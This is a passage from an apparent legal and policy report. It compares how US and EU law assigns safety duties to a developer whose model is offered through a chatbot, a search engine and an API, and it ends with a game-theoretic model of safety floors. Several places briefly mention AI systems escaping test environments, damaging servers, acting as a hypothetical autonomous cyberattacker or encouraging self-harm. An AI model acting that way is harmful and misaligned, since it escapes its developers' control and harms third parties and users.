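Newsom gave a different reason for his veto on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

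His objection is convincing for harms that depend on the setting. A model that ranks loan applicants unfairly does no such harm when it writes poems. The objection is less convincing for help with biological weapons, since someone who wants that help can look for it in any app that passes questions to a capable model. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and takes no account of where a model is used, so it does not really answer the objection. But it replaces the duty of reasonable care with duties to publish and report, which makes a badly placed threshold much less burdensome for a developer.

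### Chatbot laws and the operator

California's SB 243, also signed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots. It covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a general assistant with memory could qualify even if its developer advertises it for office work. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

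The duties are for the "operator", defined as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
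- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, it must also report each year on its crisis referrals. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

If one of the fifty companies offers a companion app built on M, that company is the operator. Running M on its servers doesn't by itself make D an operator, but D is the operator of its own chatbot if that chatbot meets the definition. An operator's duties don't depend on the number of users or the amount of training compute, so an app with a few hundred users in California has the same duties as one with millions. The app company may need D to change how M responds to a distressed teenager, but SB 243 gives it no right to information or help from D, so it has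 to negotiate for them.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Operators of AI companions must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that the companion is not human. The definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's, because it covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A developer could exempt a general chatbot from the New York law by training it not to ask such questions. That would change the product, not only its label, so it is a poor example of regulatory arbitrage.

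The California AI Transparency Act unusually makes developers responsible for what their licensees do. It applies to companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users, and requires them to put hidden markings in the images, video and audio the system creates. If such a company licenses the system to others, the contract must require them to keep the marking function, and the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has no comparable rule. California postponed the act's start from January to August 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes.

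### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate an AI developer without an AI statute, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

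In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the subpoenas, which do not themselves accuse the companies of wrongdoing, sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

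Consumer protection law can reach both a model's developer and a product's operator, because it depends on what a company did and what it told people. If D claimed that M had passed safety tests it had failed, the claim could be deceptive whether it appeared in the chatbot or on a page for API customers. A framework published under SB 53 could also be evidence in a federal case if D told consumers it followed the framework but didn't. The FTC would still need a connection to consumers, so a model's escape during internal testing that damaged another company's servers is harder to fit into Section 5 than a false statement about a chatbot's safety.

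The agency has changed its position on how far a supplier is responsible for what its customers do. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews, arguing that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order. D can therefore expect less pressure over its customers' misuse of M than over its own conduct, at least under the present commission.

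The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It usually obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

### Google and the Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

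In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She declined to accept, at that early stage, the defendants' argument that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app did not verify users' ages and that its characters presented themselves as real people.

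The claims against Google bear most directly on a company in D's position. Under the rule for component parts, a supplier can be liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating a sound component and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to integrate its models into Character.AI, and the judge allowed the claim to continue on that basis. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, based on allegations that it knew of the dangers and still supplied computing services.

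The decision has limited value as a precedent. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. One federal district court's decision also does not bind another. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had helped make it defective.

Google's alleged involvement was also much closer than D's relationship with an ordinary API customer. If a company signs up online, writes its own system prompt and never speaks to D's engineers, D has taken little part in integrating M. The plaintiff would then have to show that M itself was defective, perhaps because it encouraged self-harm in every app that did not specifically forbid this. D would have an incentive to avoid working closely with customers on their designs, although doing so might make the products safer.

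Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their product wasn't defective or that another company was at fault.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can normally sue the user but not the network. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

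Under the usual reading of the law, a chatbot's developer helps to create its answers and so gets no protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI which writes poetry goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. Two of the law's drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, agree. The opposing argument is that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. Courts have protected search engines that automatically produce short previews of web pages, and a company could compare its AI summaries to those previews. The comparison is fair for a summary that stays close to its sources, but much weaker for an answer that contains a claim found in none of them.

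The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and *Garcia* did not help settle it because the defendants based their motion to dismiss on the First Amendment, not Section 230. Some claims fall outside Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a speed filter in Snapchat because the claim concerned the company's own design, not what someone had posted. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a chatbot should have verified ages or ended a dangerous conversation.

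Splitting the model from the app creates another uncertainty. The maker of an app on M might argue that D is "another" content provider and that the app merely displayed D's information. D might blame the customer's system prompt. A court could reject both arguments, since several parties can each be partly responsible for creating the same text. But the maker of an app that passes every question straight to M, with no instructions of its own, has a better argument than D would have if D's own chatbot gave the same answer. If courts accepted the app maker's argument, protection would depend on which company's name was on the product, and a developer might prefer to reach the public through small firms.

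### Federal bills that would displace state law

| Proposal | What it would regulate | State duties it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Rules on developing models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers, by compute, revenue and spending | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
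| Senate Commerce Committee negotiations | Developers, with a power to block models | State AI laws, to an extent still under negotiation |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year suspension of state laws, known as preemption. The suspension covered model development. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would have survived, but California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers might not have.

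The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

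The two representatives narrowed the preemption in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targeted laws. The bill would preempt those laws' requirements for frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries on internal use. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably stay, because the clause does not cover how a company treats its employees.

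States could still regulate the use of AI systems, protect minors and enforce laws that do not target AI developers. SB 243 would therefore survive, even for a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. A separate California law, described in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), would also survive. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data and does not address catastrophic risk. The June draft's broader ban on rules for development could well have displaced it.

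In exchange, the bill would add federal duties in three tiers:

- **Frontier developers**, who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- **Large frontier developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they follow it.
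- **Very large frontier developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The federal bill's spending test would cover some companies that the states don't. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years would be large under the bill but not under California's SB 53. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over the same period would be large under SB 53 but not under the bill.

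The FRONTIER Act would also give more weight to how a developer offers its model. A significant change in deployment counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune or adding a feature could each qualify and so require a new transparency report. The federal definition of an incident is also wider, and includes loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

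If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. An order could apply to particular users or "channels of access", so the Secretary could close D's API and leave the chatbot running. By default, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

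The preemption clause blocks "new" obligations, so one could argue that laws already in force remain valid, despite the sponsors' stated aim. The clause also has no delayed start date, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment before their first federal framework and audit were due. If the clause does displace SB 53, Californians could be without an enforceable framework for most of that year.

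Supporters of the bill mainly want one national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic congressman Scott Peters contrasts that standard with a "fifty-state patchwork", and Republican Erin Houchin points to an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general, since New York copied most of California's law. But neither law allows the state to suspend a dangerous model, so a federal power to do so would fill a gap.

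Some opponents want more regulation and others want less. Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). However, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity days before the draft appeared.

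The administration's legislative framework also separates development from use. It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

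Senators were considering a potentially stronger "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would restore something like the central duty of SB 1047 at federal level. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

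A House Democrat has instead proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

By late September the Senate talks had stalled. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that he and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill, and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Unless Congress acts, New York's act will join California's in force on 1 January 2027.

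## What the law requires of one model offered in three ways, and where it leaves gaps

If D offers its products in both Europe and the United States, the laws of both apply to M. The comparison below assumes that D's corporate group has more than $500 million in revenue and that New York's RAISE Act is in force. Another company owns the search engine, which the Commission has designated. D's terms and marketing consistently exclude high-risk uses, and none of the fifty apps searches the web. "Frontier laws" refers to California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

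| Route | AI Act: model duties | AI Act: system duties | DSA duties | US duties | Responsible firm | EU supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's chatbot, 100 million users | Articles 53 and 55, for M | AI notice, marking of output, safeguards against banned images | Light duties, because only 40 million people use web search | Frontier laws, for M; companion-chatbot laws, if the chatbot qualifies | D | AI Office for M and the chatbot; a national authority for the DSA |
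| Search engine, 200 million users | The same | The same, for its AI answers | Full duties of a very large search engine | Frontier laws, for M | D for M; the search company for the rest | AI Office for M and the AI answers; the Commission's DSA department for the service |
| API, fifty apps with 2 million users each | The same | The same, for each app; high-risk duties from December 2027 for, say, a hiring app | Light duties or none | Frontier laws, for M; companion-chatbot laws, for some apps | D for M; each app company for its app | AI Office for M; national authorities for the apps |

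### What changes between the rows

The AI Act's model duties are the same for all three ways of offering the model. The developer documents the model once and does not take on a new set of model duties with each product, but it must keep its risk assessment current as it adds products.

D also can't take M out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to a product with good filters. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as the reason. It treats them as a way of meeting the duty to reduce risk. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, argue that even one of the most capable models can fall outside the class, for instance if near-perfect guardrails prevent it from causing systemic risk.

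D's duties for M under American law barely change either, because D deploys M in all three cases. The exception is the companion-chatbot laws, which apply to whichever company runs the chatbot.

The DSA column varies the most. The chatbot reaches half as many people as the search engine but has only light duties, because its 40 million search users fall below the 45 million threshold for heavier ones. The fifty apps together reach as many people as the chatbot, and the DSA may not apply to some of them at all.

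One company is responsible for the chatbot, two for the search engine and fifty-one for the API. Supervision under the AI Act is also divided, and even the chatbot can involve a national authority. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive power over the provider of a system like the chatbot, but not over unrelated companies that use it. If a bank gave D's chatbot to its staff, the AI Office would supervise D and a national authority would supervise the bank.

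### Seven possible gaps

The next table applies the four tests of arbitrage to seven ways D or a customer might end up with fewer duties. Lawyers and scholars have written about several of the underlying rules, but the verdicts in the table are inferences from the legal texts, not findings of a court or an authority.

| Method | Same substance | Different duty | The developer's choice | Gain | Arbitrage? |
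|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Keep search users below 45 million | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only near the threshold | Possible, within a narrow range |
| (b) Reach people through fifty apps | Partly | Not on these figures | Partly | Doubtful | Mostly a gap |
| (c) Rely on recital 118 | Yes | Only if the recital were binding | Yes | Large, if it worked | Probably not |
| (d) Modify M below the one-third threshold | Often not | Yes | No, the customer's | Little, since few would reach the threshold | A gap |
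| (e) Exclude high-risk uses in the terms | Yes | From December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (f) Keep a model internal | For some risks | Yes in the EU, less in California | Yes | Usually small | Mostly a gap |
| (g) Offer a smaller model trained from M | Depends on its capabilities | Yes | Yes | Only if M leaves the EU market | Possible |

### (a) Counting only search users

D can report 40 million users, not 100 million, because Article 3(q) of the DSA counts only the people who see search results. If the Commission counted everyone who has the search feature, as Lorente and Gardhouse propose, D's count would be more than twice the threshold.

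D may not have chosen this result, since most of its users may not need web search. But D could keep the number of search users down by making the chatbot answer more questions from memory, or by putting search behind a button. These limits would have to be strict, because a single search makes someone an active user for that month. With 100 million users, D would have to keep the share who search at least once a month below 45%, and with 150 million, below 30%.

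How much D would save depends partly on what a designation covers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. Stan reads it more narrowly, as covering "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". If the duties extend to the whole product, gaining 5 million search users could make D responsible for assessing 100 million people's conversations, which would give it more reason to stay just below the threshold.

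Even so, the saving per user is modest. The two available estimates of DSA compliance costs for a large platform, $150 million and €260 million a year, come to $1.50 and €2.60 for each of the chatbot's users. D would gain only if weaker search cost it less than that per user in lost subscriptions and advertising. Users would notice the change, because answers from memory are less current and usually lack links. The arbitrage therefore works only for a developer close to the threshold whose users care little about search. Even that developer may grow past the threshold, as ChatGPT's count of search users nearly tripled in six months of 2025.

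The Commission could close this gap by counting all users of a chatbot that can start a search without the user's request. Amending Article 3(q) would be safer, because this way of counting fits the product better than it fits the article's wording.

### (b) Reaching 100 million people through fifty apps

Each app has 2 million users, about 4% of the DSA's threshold, and the act has no rule for adding the apps' users together. But on these figures D would not avoid any top-tier duties by replacing its chatbot with the API, because the chatbot is already outside the top tier. The switch would make a difference once the chatbot had 45 million search users.

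An app that neither searches the web nor publishes users' material is not a search engine or an online platform, so it would stay outside the DSA's top tier even with 100 million users. To close the gap, legislators would have to extend the DSA to chatbots that only converse, as well as add up the apps' users.

Independent apps do poorly on the test of choice, because D can decide to sell access to M but not which apps its customers build or how many people use them. D also gives up its direct relationship with those people and much of the revenue. The app companies gain nothing they wouldn't have had with another supplier's model.

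Hacker and colleagues describe a "monoculture effect", in which one model's biased output spreads into hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. No one has to assess that combined effect unless it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. D could in principle look for the effect, but the law does not require D's customers to tell D how many users they have or what goes wrong in their apps.

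The case would be closer to arbitrage if D ran all fifty apps itself under different names. D would then control the choice, and the apps could give identical answers. An authority might argue that fifty apps for one chatbot are a single service, but the DSA does not define where one service ends and another begins. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting a service to avoid that act's thresholds, but the DSA has no equivalent clause.

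### (c) Relying on recital 118

D licenses M to a designated search engine. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk rules are presumed to cover the AI Act's corresponding duties. Read literally, this would relieve D of some or all of its Article 55 duties, even though the search company, not D, would do the DSA assessment.

The presumption would end only when someone identified a significant systemic risk that the DSA doesn't cover, so D would have a reason not to look for one.

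Hacker and colleagues think the recital can work only with the reciprocal assessment they propose. In their example, Microsoft would have to examine both how adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, changes the information people find and how Bing's reach turns a model's mistakes into a problem for society.

Since a recital can't override Article 55, D's duties probably don't change at all, and the different-duty test fails.

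The gap could reopen in practice if the AI Office accepted the search company's DSA report as sufficient evidence about M. This would mainly benefit companies that both develop a model and own a designated search engine, because they could prepare one assessment instead of two.

### (d) Modifying M below the one-third threshold

D can't use this route itself, because the Commission treats D's later changes to M as part of the same model. The gap matters when a customer modifies M with less than 6.7×10^25 FLOP, a third of M's training compute. If M has a trillion parameters, the customer could train it on about 11 trillion more tokens before reaching that figure.

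In the full guidelines, the one-third figure is only "an indicative criterion" of a significant change, which supports the case-by-case reading of the rule. The Commission could therefore argue that a firm that removed M's safeguards with little compute had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, though the firm could object that it had relied on the published threshold.

A customer that did become the provider would have to notify the European Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, as well as describe its changes. This is because M has systemic risk, so the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

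According to a footnote on API fine-tuning in the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If D lets customers upload training examples but keeps the modified weights on its own servers, D might count as the modifier. The change would then stay within M's lifecycle, and D would have to cover it in its risk assessment. Customers that hold the weights themselves would be in a different position.

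D arguably also remains responsible for small modifications made by others. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. One can infer that D should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, but the guidelines do not state this as a rule. Such a rule would help little if D had licensed the weights to a company it could no longer monitor.

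A firm selling an uncensored version of M would benefit most from the gap. But the threshold hardly affects anyone's decisions, because the European Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present. Such a firm would make the same changes without the threshold. The modified model may also be more dangerous than M, so selling it differs from offering M in more than legal form. The law lacks a duty that depends on the effect of a modification, and bringing two existing duties closer together would not create one.

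### (e) Excluding high-risk uses while the model still performs them

A hiring product and a general chatbot built on M can rank the same CVs in much the same way. From December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only to the hiring product, provided that D consistently excludes hiring from the chatbot's purposes. D controls that exclusion, which saves it the cost of a conformity assessment, and it can still collect subscriptions from employers who ignore the terms. This difference in duties passes all four tests.

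The Commission's draft guidelines do not prevent this. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) quotes them as saying that "merely asserting" an exclusion is insufficient if the product's overall presentation promotes the high-risk use, but D's presentation would not promote it. DLA Piper argue that the employer may take on a provider's duties, but D would keep its saving even if a ruling went against the employer.

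Model-level duties may fill part of the gap. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which would oblige D to assess and reduce bias in M itself. They cite research in which implicit bias increased with model size in the Llama and GPT families, though they concede that the evidence on this link is mixed. They also argue that biased hiring harms the EU market by preventing good matches between workers and jobs.

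They also point out that bias in the most advanced models does more harm because people use and trust those models more widely. This part of their argument is weaker, because it concerns the models' reach, while the definition requires a risk specific to advanced capabilities. Even if the AI Office accepted the argument, reducing M's average bias would not give a rejected applicant the logs and human oversight that the high-risk rules require.

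It is less clear whether D's conduct would be objectionable, because a law based on purpose gives developers a reason to limit the purposes of general products. Excluding a use is easiest to defend when D enforces the exclusion and hardest when D knowingly profits from the excluded use.

### (f) Keeping a model inside the company

Suppose D has also trained a stronger model in a new pre-training run and does not plan to sell it. How the AI Act treats this model depends on what D does with it. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from internal use regardless of the purpose, as long as D is a large frontier developer.

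| Internal use | AI Act model duties | SB 53 duties on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Research on D's next model | Exempt | Apply |
| Writing the code for D's chatbot | Disputed | Apply |
| Screening D's job applicants in the EU | Apply | Apply |

The screening example counts as placing a model on the market because the European Commission's list of ways to do so includes internal use that affects people's rights in the EU. Whether writing code counts is disputed because the list also includes internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties".

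The Commission may sometimes learn about an unreleased model, because a provider should estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission if it expects to cross the threshold. But a developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A developer that intends to keep its model in-house could therefore argue that it has no duty to notify, though no court has considered that argument.

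Some dangers are much the same whether a model is used internally or launched publicly. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the model can escape its developer's control. Other dangers clearly differ, because the public can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon. Exempting research from some duties therefore makes sense, but exempting it from the duties on security and loss of control is harder to justify.

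D would rarely keep a valuable model off the market just to avoid these duties, since the lost revenue would normally exceed the savings. A developer with other reasons to hold a model back would get the exemption at no extra cost. This is therefore mostly a gap, although D could use it to postpone duties by running a finished model internally for some months before launch.

California's rule closes the gap for D, but not for a laboratory that uses its models only internally and so earns too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

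### (g) Offering a smaller model trained from M

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If D uses M to train a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the training takes 3×10^24 FLOP, at six operations per parameter for each token. The student is a general-purpose model, so D owes the Article 53 duties for it. But its training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk and far below the American threshold of 10^26.

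The European Commission does not count the compute that went into training the teacher. If it did, any student of M would start at 2×10^26 FLOP. It does count some of the teacher's later work, depending on the method:

| How D makes the student | Compute added to the student's total |
|---|---|
| M writes training text that D keeps private | All the compute spent writing it, including text D discards |
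| M writes training text that is publicly accessible | None |
| D builds the student from M's own weights | The compute that trained those weights |

The rule on private text limits how much unpublished text from M the student can be trained on while staying below the threshold. A trillion-parameter model uses about 2×10^12 FLOP to generate a token. The student is 7×10^24 FLOP below the threshold, which is enough for M to generate 3.5 trillion tokens. If D kept only the best tenth, it would have 350 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the student's training text. D could avoid the limit by publishing everything M generated, but competitors could then train on it too.

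The law also leaves some room for error in measuring compute, because a provider may use any estimation method it believes is accurate within 30%. A model honestly estimated at 9.5×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used about 1.2×10^25.

The Commission could counter the whole strategy by treating the student as a version of M, with M's duties. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run as the same model, and they mention distillation as one reason for defining a model so broadly. But the rule that leaves out the teacher's compute would have much less purpose if every student automatically inherited its teacher's classification. A student with its own pre-training run is probably better read as a new model, though the guidelines don't settle the point.

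If the student is a new model, the Commission can still designate it under Annex XIII, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which would often not be the case. Hacker and colleagues criticise this standard as a "moving target", because a model can stop being one of the most advanced while its risks and uses stay the same. They would define systemic risk without comparing models to the frontier, and decide separately which models should carry the extra duties, using criteria such as benchmark scores, release date or the provider's size. A benchmark test would suit distillation better than a compute test does, because it would measure what the student had learned from M.

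The same-substance test also depends on capabilities. If the student writes emails as well as M but can't help anyone design a pathogen, D's lighter duties for it are justified. If the student has kept M's dangerous capabilities, D is offering much the same risk under lighter duties. Only an evaluation of the student can show which is true, but Article 55 requires D to evaluate it only if it is in the systemic-risk class.

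D already has a commercial reason to distil M, because a small model costs less to run. While M remains on the EU market, D still owes the Article 55 duties for it. D could avoid more duties by withdrawing M from that market and offering Europeans only the student. It would then be using M internally to produce training data for a European product. D could call this development work, but the Commission might call it a process essential to that product, which would bring M's duties back. This combination of gaps (f) and (g) is probably the most promising one for a developer seeking to avoid duties, and no authority has ruled on it.

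In the United States, California's SB 53 does not expressly count a teacher model's compute toward its student model's total. However, an emergency suspension of M under the proposed FRONTIER Act could reach the student too.

### Splitting the model and the product between sister companies

Legislators have recently narrowed another gap. The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same provider had developed both. D could have kept M and transferred the chatbot to a sister company, and a national authority might then have supervised the chatbot instead. The duties would have stayed the same, but D could have chosen a less experienced or less active supervisor. The amended Article 75 prevents this by also covering models and systems from different providers in "the same undertaking".

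A chatbot company in which D held only a small minority stake might still fall outside the undertaking, even if the two firms cooperated closely through contracts. The wording also applies only to supervision. Under the guidelines on modifying models, the test is instead whether a company is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A sister company that fine-tuned M on its own initiative could argue that it met this test. The AI Office would probably resist that argument, but the word "undertaking" in Article 75 does not refute it.

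### Where duties overlap

A developer can face duplicated work as well as gaps. The overlap would be greatest if D bought the designated search engine. D would then have to assess the risk of election manipulation twice, once for M under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice (if D had signed it) and once for the search engine under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues note that the Code's category of harmful manipulation partly overlaps with the DSA's list of risks. They also report that other scholars expect fragmented, conflicting or duplicate assessments to become a serious practical problem.

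One assessment would cover what M's advanced capabilities add to the risk, and the other would cover how the whole service affects elections. D could use much of the same evidence for both, but it would have to write separate reports, and the DSA would also require an independent audit.

D may also have to report a single incident to three authorities, each using a different definition of an incident. Suppose M, acting without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack that seriously disrupted critical infrastructure in Europe and caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the Code, D would have two days to send a first report to the AI Office. It would have 72 hours to report in New York and fifteen days in California.

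Penalties may overlap as well. If the search engine's image tool undressed people in photographs, D could face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act's new ban and up to 6% under the DSA. The European Parliament and Council tell authorities to respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct, to take earlier final fines into account and to keep the total proportionate. Authorities should also exchange views regularly, but this instruction is in a recital, and they could still disagree about whether two breaches are the same conduct. If D does not comply, the AI Office can also charge it the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

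Given this duplication, the idea behind recital 118 makes more sense than its wording. Accepting the same test results under both laws would save work without reducing anyone's duties, but presuming that one assessment satisfies both could leave risks unexamined. D could avoid some of the work by letting the Commission's departments share its documents, but that would also allow each department to use them as evidence against D. A company that expects an investigation may therefore prefer to file everything twice.

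## Formal models and policy arguments about where safety duties should fall

A safety duty on one company can change how much other companies spend on safety. If the law requires every app company to reach a minimum level of safety, the developer of the underlying model may spend less on making the model safe, because the app companies have to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that such a rule can leave the final product less safe than no rule would.

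### The game

The players are a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for one use. The technology has two attributes, performance and safety, which both start at zero. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build, and pays for it.
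4. The specialist improves the technology further, or leaves it as it is, and pays for any improvement.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms split as agreed.

Either firm can withdraw, and then both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. The developer brings safety to a level β₀ and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. Each unit of final safety earns revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The profits are:

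- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety improvement it makes, scaled by c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the specialist. Without a floor, the specialist does best by adding (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever it receives. The developer can predict this, and its own best level is δr/2c₀.

### A worked case

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all $100 million and the firms split revenue equally. The first and last rows below are Laufer and colleagues' example, scaled up to these dollar amounts. The other rows apply their formulas with the equal split held fixed.

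| Floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | $20m | $4m |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | $41.4m | $0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | $12.5m | $31.25m |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25m | $25m |

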